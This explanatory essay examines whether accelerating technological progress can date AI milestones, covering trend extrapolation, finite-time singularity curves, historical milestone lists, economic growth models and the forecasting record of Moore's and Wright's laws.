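# Can accelerating technological progress tell us when AI will reach practical milestones?

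## What does it mean to date a milestone from accelerating progress?

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technology will be able to do something, or how far it will have advanced by a given year. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the impression that the gaps between advances are getting shorter. The best-known version of this idea is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". By this reasoning, if the last three gaps between milestones were ten, five and two years, the next milestone should be close.

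To date a milestone from accelerating progress, someone has to measure something, draw a curve through the measurements, extend the curve, and match a point on it with an event in the world.

### Trends, base rates and targets

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the method rests on observable data and has a reasonable record in neighbouring fields such as computer chips. They say its weakness is that it assumes continuity. A fitted curve contains no information about future breakthroughs or plateaus.

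The main alternative is to ask how long similar things took before. A couple planning a new kitchen can add up the builder's tasks and arrive at six weeks, or they can find out that the last ten kitchens in the street took eleven weeks on average. The eleven weeks are a base rate, and the ten kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the base rate comes. This method doesn't require a theory of why kitchens run late, but it does require a class that fits, and people can reasonably disagree about which one does (kitchens in this street, kitchens by this builder, all building work in old houses). Sarma and colleagues doubt that history provides much of a reference class for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level, because nothing like it has happened before. This is less of a concern for AI that does a narrow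 job, since offices and hospitals have adopted many new tools before.

The meaning of a date also depends on the event being dated. A translation program that gets 95 of 100 test sentences right has crossed a capability threshold, which is a given level on a measured scale. A hospital that every day hands patients machine-translated discharge instructions, with no translator checking them, has reached a practical milestone, which means AI does a job routinely and reliably outside a test. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it measurably affects society. They note that a researcher who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different events. They add that a test score alone doesn't establish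 that a capability exists, since a benchmark can establish narrow performance while broad ability in real conditions remains hard to verify.

### Three shapes of growth

Let x be the measured quantity, x0 its value at the start and t the time since then.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period: x(t) = x0 + k·t, where k is the amount per period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period: x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. In superexponential growth, T itself shrinks over time. Both exponential and superexponential growth can be written as x(t) = x0 · 2^n(t), where n(t) is the number of doublings up to time t. For exponential growth, n(t) is t/T, while for superexponential growth, n(t) rises at an increasing rate.

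Linear, exponential and superexponential growth are easy to tell apart on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying by the same factor always adds the same height. The climb from 1 to 2 is as tall as the climb from 500 to 1,000. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1/T doublings per unit of time, while linear growth flattens and superexponential growth bends upward. On an ordinary chart, every exponential seems to take off near the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends, so a steep curve there doesn't show that the doubling time has changed.

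The choice of scale can matter as much as the data. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better. He sees the same problem in overall measures of AI progress, which may show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another.

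### The same curve with different gaps

Suppose a quantity doubles every T years, where T is constant. Growing from level a to level b takes T · log2(b/a) years, which depends only on the ratio of the two levels. The pattern of time gaps between milestones therefore depends on which levels someone chose as milestones.

| Levels chosen as milestones | First gap | Second gap | Third gap |
|---|---|---|---|
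| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 year | 0.585 years | 0.415 years |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1, 2, 8, 64 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

An observer who had only the top row would report that milestones are arriving ever faster, while one who had only the bottom row would report a slowdown, even though both rows come from the same curve and the bottom one just covers a longer stretch. Linear growth would give equal gaps in the top row and lengthening gaps in the middle row. We can't learn anything about the doubling time from a list of dates unless we also know how high each milestone lies on the scale.

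The gaps in the top row also shrink towards zero, and the step from 99 to 100 takes about five days. But the curve has a finite value at every date, reaching 1,000 after about ten years and a million after about twenty. Gaps can therefore keep shrinking forever without converging on a date.

### Where a finite date comes from

Some superexponential curves reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. If S is the total time for all the doublings, everything after the first term is the same series scaled down by 0.9, so S = 4 + 0.9·S, which gives S = 40. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months. Ten are complete after about 26 months, when the quantity has grown about a thousandfold, twenty after 35.1 months (a millionfold), and thirty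 after 38.3 (a billionfold). The curve's formula is x(t) = x0 · (1 − t/40)^(−6.58), with t in months, which requires dividing by zero at t = 40.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used a rule close to this in *Timelines Forecast* to estimate when AI would be able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. They worked from the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task, in skilled-human time, an AI can complete at a stated success rate. In their model, the first doubling of the time horizon took 4.5 months. In the superexponential version, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the time horizon would become infinite at 45 months. Lifland gave this version a 45% chance, a plain exponential 45%, and doublings that get slower 10%. Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50% and 10%. They have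 since replaced the model.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal calculates when progress becomes infinite under the 10% rule. The time required is the first doubling time divided by the reduction per doubling, here 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, and it depends on neither the starting level nor the target. An AI that starts a billion times further back still reaches any finite level within 40 months, provided its first doubling also takes 4 months. On a steady exponential with a 4-month doubling time, those thirty extra doublings would add ten years. titotal reports that when a reader cut the starting time horizon in the published simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026.

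The date comes almost entirely from two numbers, and data can hardly pin down one of them, the reduction per doubling. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the first three doublings last 11.4 months rather than 10.8. That difference of about 17 days would be very hard to see in noisy measurements, yet the infinite point moves from 40 months to 80. titotal objected that the original forecast treated the 10% as a fixed number, with no uncertainty and little explanation. He allows the defence that the curve is only an approximation over a short stretch, and that the forecasters switch to another method once it passes their threshold. On that defence, they can use the curve for the years before the infinite point without believing in the point itself, but the curve is as steep as it is in those years because it is heading towards that point.

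Some arguments support expecting this shape in AI. Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks needs fewer new skills than going from one day to two. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that, in software work that is easy to check, an AI that keeps noticing and repairing its own mistakes has no natural limit on task length, so beyond some point each doubling should come more easily than the last. titotal replies to Lifland and Jurkovic that an amateur with tutorials can manage a week's job while a year's job takes real experience, and that AI systems have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. These arguments are about the direction in which the doubling time moves, and none of them yields 10% or any other figure.

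Faster-than-exponential growth doesn't have to reach infinity at a finite date either. It does so only if the times for successive doublings add up to a finite total, and they can shrink towards zero without doing that. If the doublings take 4 months, 2 months, 1.33 months, 1 month and so on (4 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4...), the total grows without limit. Growth on this schedule never reaches infinity, even though it is well ahead of the 10% rule early on, with ten doublings in under 12 months against 26. Ord gives a simpler example. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the next and so on is growing superexponentially, but it is finite at every date. He concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a finite date for infinity without strong assumptions about the form of the curve.

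### Why real processes leave the curve

In the 40-month example, the 47th doubling takes less than a day, and later ones take less than an hour, then less than a second. But anything that improves by going round a loop (build a system, use it to build a better one) needs some minimum time for each round, which Ord calls the generation time. It is seconds for an AI that rewrites the software wrapped around a fixed model, months for designing a better training run, and decades for a successor to today's chip-making machines. He argues that a singularity, the point at which a curve reaches infinity, requires generation times to fall towards zero fast enough, and he thinks it highly unlikely that they can. Once they stop falling, growth becomes a fast exponential if each round multiplies the quantity, or a straight line if each round adds a fixed amount. The quantity may also be limited by something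 such as hardware or training data, in which case the curve is the start of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off.

An infinite value is not a problem in one special case. Ord considers a machine rated by its average time between failures. When the machine stops failing altogether, its rating becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen from above 99% to 100%. The curve ends there, and the only change is that the machine now does one kind of task without error.

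World population is a real example of a finite-date curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* whose title gave a date, Friday, 13 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that they fitted an equation to 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years. The population had been doubling in less and less time. According to Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026), continuing that acceleration brought the doubling time to zero on the date in the title. Von Foerster meant the date as a warning about unchecked growth and did not expect the population to become infinite.

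During the 1970s and 1980s, the equation came closer than many professional projections, according to IBTimes UK, and population fell behind it only around 1993. But Johansen and Sornette note in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that the growth rate had already peaked in 1970. The equation kept giving good population figures for two decades after the acceleration behind it had stopped, so a good recent fit does not show that acceleration is continuing. Johansen and Sornette fitted their own finite-date curve to population and economic output and got 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted that date as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, which had probably already begun.

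### The argument in four premises

An argument that dates an AI milestone from acceleration needs all of the following.

1. Progress has accelerated.
2. It will go on accelerating, at least until the milestone.
3. The milestone lies on the measured trend, so that some level of the measured quantity is enough for the job.
4. Nothing slower than the trend sets the date.

Each premise can fail separately. Premise 1 fails if the gaps shrank only because of where someone placed the milestones, or if the upward bend disappears on another reasonable scale. Premise 2 failed for population growth after premise 1 had held for centuries. Premise 3 fails if the translation program's test score keeps rising while the program still misreads handwritten drug names, which the test does not contain. Premise 4 fails if a hospital has a program that reads the drug names perfectly but still has to wait two years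 for its insurer and regulator.

Evidence for one premise does little to support the others, and the argument needs all four. A forecaster who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give all four together about 41%. That is the chance that the argument works, not the chance that the milestone comes soon, which could happen even if a premise is false. For example, a quantity that doubles every year, with no acceleration, reaches eight times its present level in three years. If eight times is enough for the milestone and no slower process delays it, three years is the right forecast even though premise 1 is false.

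## Have the gaps between technical milestones really been shrinking?

Kurzweil first set out the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and argued for it more fully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage supplies the tools for making the next. A method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, improves exponentially until its potential runs out. Then a new method replaces it, a change he calls a paradigm shift, and growth continues. In his account, the first steps, towards primitive cells, took billions of years, while major shifts took tens of millions of years in the Cambrian explosion, a century or two by AD 1000, and only a few years by 2001. He estimated that the time per shift was halving every decade.

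Gaps that halve every ten years don't converge on a date, and Kurzweil accepts this. He uses "the Singularity" for a time when technical change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow, and he says growth rates will remain finite even then. His date for it, 2045, is therefore the year he expects a curve to pass a level he chose. By then, he says in a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines.

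### Series that converge on a date

Other writers have modelled each gap as a fixed fraction of the one before, which does lead to a finite date. In *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983), the astronomer Gerald Hawkins listed irreversible changes in how people see the world, including the inventions of imagery, writing, mathematics and printing. He called them mindsteps and fitted an equation to the waits between them. The equation put the next mindstep in 2021, the two after that in 2045 and 2051, and the limit of the series in 2053. The waits of 24 and 6 years imply that each wait is a quarter of the previous one, so all the waits after 2051 add up to two years.

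The first of those dates has passed, but it is hard to say whether Hawkins was right. He described the kind of change to expect but didn't name an event, and he thought nobody had truly anticipated the earlier mindsteps.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber chose milestones in the history of computing with gaps that roughly halve each time. They are the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer in the 1830s, the theory of computation and the first working programmable machines between 1931 and 1941, and the World Wide Web in 1990. The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. From this pattern, he inferred that the next radical change was due by 2015 and that the series would converge between 2030 and 2040.

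He then extended the pattern to 40,000 years of history, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, the first high civilisations and writing appeared 64 lifetimes before, the first steam engines four, and personal computers and the Web half a lifetime. Schmidhuber put the error in each date at not much more than 10%. Like Hawkins, he didn't name the event that was due next. A supporter who nominated the neural networks that took over speech and image recognition in the 2010s would be choosing the event after seeing what had happened.

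### A list can shrink without any acceleration

Schmidhuber had doubts about his own list. He asked what a historian in 1525 might have concluded from the arrival of printing in Europe around 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, and if the gaps kept halving, history would converge around 1540.

He suspected that such lists reflect how people remember. If we give about the same amount of memory to the period between four and eight lifetimes ago as to that between two and four, we remember only the most important of the older events, which lie far apart. He also said that he might be seeing the patterns he wanted to see, because he was born in 1963 and would like to witness the convergence.

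The gaps in a list of milestones can shrink even if the pace of events never changes. Suppose someone compiling a list in 2026 keeps one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 10 years ago and one from last year. The events date from 1026, 1926, 2016 and 2025, so the gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years. Someone following the same rule in 1926 would have kept events from 926, 1826, 1916 and 1925. The gaps would have been the same, and history would have seemed to speed up towards 1926.

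Kurzweil argues that the pattern doesn't depend on his own choice of events, because lists by various historians show the same speed-up. Schmidhuber replies that these historians are all contemporary and presumably share the bias. I think Schmidhuber is right that agreement among the lists can't rule out a bias shared by everyone looking back from the same period, though it does make it unlikely that one compiler invented the pattern.

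Lists from different periods would be a better check. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), a statistical study of world output, includes an early one. In 1947 François Meyer picked out four upswings in human history, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. Each gap is about 40% of the one before, and if that continued, the series would converge around 2200, though four dates are very few to fit a curve to. Hawkins's series converges in 2053 and Schmidhuber's by 2040. The gaps shrink in all three lists, but the convergence dates are spread over about 150 years.

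### Why the charts look so straight

Kurzweil's milestone charts plot the age of each event against the time to the next event, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, but much of that straightness comes from the choice of axes, so it is weaker evidence for a law of accelerating progress than it looks.

Let a be the age of an event, and suppose the next event is r times younger, with an age of a/r. The gap between them is a · (1 − 1/r), and so

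log(gap) = log(a) + log(1 − 1/r).

The points lie exactly on a straight line if r is constant, and they stay close to one even if r varies a lot. When r is 2, the gap is 50% of the age, and when r is 10, it is 90%. These percentages differ by less than a factor of two, which is small on a chart whose axes may cover a factor of a billion.

*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) gives dates for 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. Theodore Modis is a physicist and forecaster who has worked on such lists for more than twenty years. Some of his milestones, with their ages in the year 2000, are as follows.

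| Milestone | Age in years | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 57% |
| Earliest rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 75% |
| Wheel and writing | 5,450 | 2,914 | 53% |
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 487 | 287 | 59% |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 90% |

Over the first twelve milestones, the gaps fall from 400,000 years to 46 years, but each gap is between 44% and 90% of the earlier milestone's age. On average, each milestone is about 2.4 times as old as the next, close to the ratio Schmidhuber's memory rule would produce.

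An event would fall far below the line only if the next one came soon after it, relative to how long ago the event happened. Compilers tend to merge such pairs. Modis combines the Renaissance, the printing press and the scientific method into one milestone dated 1513, although printing reached Europe decades earlier and the scientific method took shape over the following century or more.

The recent end of such a chart also depends on which year the ages are counted back from. The year 2000 is 50 years before 2050 but only 5 years before 2005. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson plotted world output over two million years, counting back from 2050, a date he calls "somewhat arbitrary". He added a second chart that doesn't need a reference year because it plots growth rates against output.

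Another problem is that long lists combine very different processes. Kurzweil's history runs from cells to the Web, but the speed of natural selection has no obvious connection to the speed of engineering. The trend also depends on where the list starts. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describes an early cosmic phase, lasting a few billion years, in which the growth of complexity was slowing down.

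### Smaller steps

Even if the list of dates is perfect, each milestone may be a smaller advance than the last. Suppose three successive milestones take 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a unit of progress. Dividing each gain by the time it took gives 1, 0.75 and 0.5 units per year, so the rate of progress halves even though the gaps between milestones shrink.

Modis gets the size of each step from an assumption. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds times the years until the next one, then assumes that all his milestones are equally important, because each reshaped human development. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore a constant divided by the gap that follows it. A short gap means a large gain by definition, so his method cannot detect the case in the previous paragraph.

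With that assumption, Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to the gains and finds that we are at its peak. In his table, the gap after the Renaissance is 287 years, the gap after the industrial revolution is 103, and the next three are 46, 46 and 28. The gap is about 27 years at the curve's peak and lengthens afterward. He dates the AI milestone to 2023 and expects the next cluster of comparable milestones, perhaps in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, around 2050.

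The curve has three adjustable numbers and is fitted to only thirteen data points, and the location of its peak depends heavily on the last few points. Modis could reasonably have dated AI to 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The last gap would then be 17 years instead of 28, the last gain would be about 65% larger, and the gaps would still be shrinking quickly.

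His earlier forecasts also changed. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) used thirteen sets of milestones going back to the big bang and concluded that the growth of complexity had already reached its maximum rate. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* puts the peak of his fitted growth rate around 1990. In an update of the 2002 paper twenty years later, Modis expected the next milestone around 2033 and thought it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The 2026 list, which covers only human history, already includes AI, dated ten years before 2033. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that one can read his earlier milestones either as the first half of an S-curve or as the approach to a singularity.

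Modis does have a good argument against extrapolating the acceleration. In the update he calculates that an exponential trend would have brought milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he sees none. Modis (2012) had already pointed out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century.

Similarly, under Kurzweil's own rule, a paradigm shift took four years in 2001 and the time has halved every decade since, so a shift should now take about eight and a half months. Someone who counts every new AI model as a shift can find gaps that short, but would have to argue that each model matters as much as the World Wide Web did. However, recent events are hard to rate because their importance depends on what people later build on them.

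### Counting inventions per person

The physicist Jonathan Huebner counted inventions and discoveries instead of measuring the gaps between them. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. A curve through the results peaks in 1873. His second measure, patents granted to US residents divided by the US population, peaked in 1916. He estimated that technology was at 85% of an economic limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

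The main problem is that Huebner divides the number of innovations per year by world population. He acknowledges that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. World population grew by a factor of 3.77 between 1900 and 2000, so even a constant number of innovations per year would appear in his chart as a 73% fall. A declining rate per person may well mean that invention is getting harder, but we need the total rate to date a milestone, and his total did not fall in the same way.

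The counts are also uneven. The source has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner makes a fair argument that removing such minor entries would make the recent decline steeper, but their inclusion means that a routine mission counts as much as a fundamental invention. Reason (2005) reports that the patent rate had halved by 1985 but was back at 75% of its peak by 1999. Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* adds that patent laws changed a lot over those two centuries. It also reports a high correlation, 0.865, between Huebner's index and figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. As with Kurzweil's historians, though, agreement between modern compilers doesn't remove a bias they share.

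Modis and Huebner both argue that innovation has peaked or is peaking, but the peaks they identify are about 150 years apart. I don't think either has established a slowdown. Their work does show that the same kind of evidence can support acceleration, a recent peak or a long decline, depending on how researchers weight the events.

### Economic growth

World economic output doesn't require anyone to choose milestones, and it measures something of obvious importance. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson divides its history into three long periods of steady growth:

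- Hunting and gathering, when the human population doubled about every 250,000 years.
- Farming, when the farming population, and with it output, doubled about every 900 years.
- Industry, when output doubles about every 15 years.

The earliest figure is rough. Economists use population as a guide to output for most of history because people's incomes stayed near subsistence. The figure comes from an estimate that the population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over 2 million years, which is between eight and nine doublings. But the differences between the periods are so large that growth would still have accelerated even if the estimates contained big errors.

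Researchers disagree about the shape of the acceleration. Hanson thinks growth was exponential within each period and that nearly all the acceleration happened in two transitions, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. When he fitted a sequence of exponentials to the data, the average error was below 2%. A smooth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date had an average error of 10%, and the best fit put that date at 2004.

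In Roodman's model, growth accelerates continuously. He estimates that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy raised to the power 0.55, so without random shocks, each doubling takes about 32% less time than the one before. His median date for infinite output is 2047. He doesn't believe output will become infinite, but he thinks the acceleration has a better theoretical explanation than steady growth does. A larger economy can support more inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. On this view, the steady growth of the last two centuries could be a temporary departure from the long-run trend.

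If Roodman is right, the long-run trend can help us forecast the coming decades. But if Hanson is right, we would have to forecast another rare transition from only two or three earlier ones. His own attempts show how difficult this is. He assumed that the industrial era would last for as many doublings as an earlier era. Depending on which era he used for comparison, he got dates of 1976 and 1996 in his preferred model, and about 2075 in the later article.

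Recent growth fits neither a continuing acceleration nor a new transition. Hanson writes that growth was relatively steady between 1950 and 2003 and that the figures give little support for a recent speed-up. Roodman notes that world output doubled in the 19 years between 2000 and 2019, somewhat longer than Hanson's figure of 15. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

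Productivity may even be growing more slowly than exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares two models of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Across countries and periods, a model in which productivity rises by similar amounts each year fits the data better than one in which it rises by similar percentages. *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth* (Nordhaus, 2015) looked for economic signs of an approaching singularity and concluded that it was not near, but the paper predates the recent progress in AI.

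The accelerating view makes a prediction that we will be able to check. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* projects that world output doubles in the 20 years to 2025, doubles again in the 10 years to 2035, and then keeps doubling faster and faster until 2043. The doubling by 2035 would require growth of about 7% a year, nearly twice the 3.7% average from 2000 to 2019.

The same post argues that someone in 10,000 BC could have dated almost any ambitious technical milestone to within a few percent just by estimating when the industrial revolution would come. This is probably true, but a 3% error over 12,000 years is 360 years. A trend can be very informative about the broad course of history and still be useless for predicting whether something will happen in 2030 or 2080.

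### Acceleration in a single technology

Some technologies can speed up while the economy as a whole stays steady. Hanson explains that when one part of a complex system improves by equal steps, the gains to the whole get smaller. His example is the personal computer, whose power for a given price doubled every couple of years while people typing documents noticed only small improvements.

Kurzweil has direct evidence of acceleration in computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Here a shorter doubling time means faster growth, because every doubling multiplies speed by the same factor. Kurzweil still chose the machines, but other researchers can repeat the analysis with different ones.

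The first premise therefore holds for world output over the last 10,000 years and, on Kurzweil's figures, for computing in the twentieth century. The evidence is against it for world output since 1950. To apply the premise to AI, a forecaster would need to show that the doubling time of some measured AI capability has fallen, which dates for fire, printing and the steam engine can't show.

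## How well have exponential trends predicted technology?

To be useful for dating a milestone, a trend has to continue but doesn't have to accelerate. Researchers have used historical records of dozens of products, from beer to DNA sequencing, to test how dependable steady trends are. Most of the tests use unit cost because it is available for many technologies and can be compared across them.

### Improvement with time and with production

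In 1965 the chemist Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. Researchers now use the name Moore's law for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost(t) = cost(0) · e^(−μt)

Here t is the time in years and μ is the rate of decline. When μ is 0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves in about seven years.

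Wright's law relates cost to experience instead of time. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. As a formula,

cost = c · Q^(−w)

where Q is the number of units ever made, and c and w are constants. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), which is 0.8 when w is 0.32.

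Under Moore's law a product's cost falls with time, whereas under Wright's law it falls only as more of the product is made. Suppose the cost of a battery falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every two years. The cost then halves in about six years under either law. If sales slump and total production takes four years to double, the cost still halves in about six years under Moore's law but takes more than twelve under Wright's law.

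Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these two laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The technologies ranged from aluminium and beer to computers and aircraft, according to MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*. The researchers tested each formula by hindcasting, which means fitting it to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened later. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind.

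The two laws performed alike because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If total production grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = w · g, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues estimated μ, w and g separately for each technology and found that the equation held closely.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues got a similar result with 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They showed that Wright's law can clearly outperform Moore's law only if production grows irregularly, which it rarely does. Their test also favored Wright's law by using the true production figures for the forecast years, whereas a real forecaster would have to predict production before using Wright's law to estimate a date.

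We can't tell from these records whether slower production would slow progress. Lafond and colleagues mention studies in which products improved a lot before anyone had made many of them. They also note that causation may run the other way, since lower prices attract more buyers and so raise production.

Some more complicated formulas forecast worse in the same comparison. One by the economist William Nordhaus, which combines Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final ranking. Another, which combined total and annual production, did worse at long horizons, which they attribute to its extra parameter. This is a reason to be wary of superexponential curves too, since they also add a parameter, the reduction per doubling.

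### From an error formula to a range of dates

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong a steady trend is likely to be. They model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) − μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm of the cost falls by μ, the drift, and also moves up or down by a random shock, n(t). The shocks average zero and have a typical size, or standard deviation, of K. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a bad year leaves the cost higher in all later years than it would otherwise have been. The older method fits a line through the data and treats a bad year as a temporary departure from that line.

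To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and continue the average change of the last m years. At a horizon of τ years, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which add up year after year. The second comes from not knowing the true drift. An estimate averaged over m noisy years is typically off by K/√m, and a forecast τ years ahead multiplies that error by τ. The second term is larger when τ exceeds m, so if a forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, the error in the estimated drift is likely to matter more than future shocks.

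They tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, apparently because good years tend to follow good years and bad years bad ones. With one extra parameter for this correlation, the same for every technology, the model matched the errors well. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough for that test.

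The choice of technologies probably makes the results look better than a real forecaster's would. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. A forecaster at the start couldn't have known which technologies would fail to improve, because the whole record includes the years being forecast. The test therefore measures how precise a trend is for technologies that do keep improving.

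Solar panels illustrate how to turn the error into a range of dates. The price of a solar module fell from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, to $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimate μ at 0.10 and K at 0.15 from the 33 yearly changes since 1980. Suppose someone in 2013 wants to know when the price will fall to a third of its current level. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so at 0.10 a year the central forecast is 11 years, or 2024.

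The typical error at that horizon is the square root of 0.15² · (11 + 121/33), which is 0.57. Converted from logarithms, this means that the price in 2024 has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the forecast. For dates, we need the years in which the expected fall is one typical error short of the target, and one typical error past it:

0.10 · τ − 1.10 = ± 0.15 · √(τ + τ²/33)

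The solutions are about 7 and 19 years, so in the model the price has a one-in-six chance of falling to a third by 2020 and a five-in-six chance by 2032. The table below compares this case with two others that have the same μ and K.

| Data and assumptions | One-in-six chance | Even chance | Five-in-six chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 yearly changes, independent shocks | 7 years | 11 years | 19 years |
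| 33 yearly changes, correlated shocks as in the tests | 6 years | 11 years | 24 years |
| 5 yearly changes, independent shocks | 6 years | 11 years | 38 years |

The central date is the same in all three rows, the early date hardly changes, and nearly all the uncertainty is on the late side. With only five yearly changes, the chance that the price has fallen to a third never rises above about 93%, however far ahead we look, because five noisy years are too few to rule out a flat underlying trend.

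Fast-moving technologies have this problem too, because their progress tends to be noisier. Across their whole sample, Farmer and Lafond found that K, the measure of this noise, rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year, but K was so large that one ordinary bad year could cancel nearly all of the expected gain.

Nagy and colleagues used a different error model, and their forecast range also widened quickly. Using data through 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

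### The effort behind a steady trend

Leading chips contained 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, according to *Summary* (Harris, 2024), an account of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against a technological singularity. That is 25 doublings in 50 years, almost exactly the rate Moore forecast in 1975. But the industry needed more and more effort to sustain that rate.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth in transistor counts with the amount of research behind it. They estimate that maintaining about the same rate of progress under Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. That increase is equivalent to growth of about 7% a year, or a doubling of research effort roughly every ten years.

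A chart of transistor counts doesn't show this. Someone who extends the line is also assuming, perhaps without knowing it, that companies will keep expanding their research at about the same pace. That assumption can be reasonable for a young industry with fast-growing sales, but it becomes less reasonable as the research budget grows to a large share of what customers are willing to spend.

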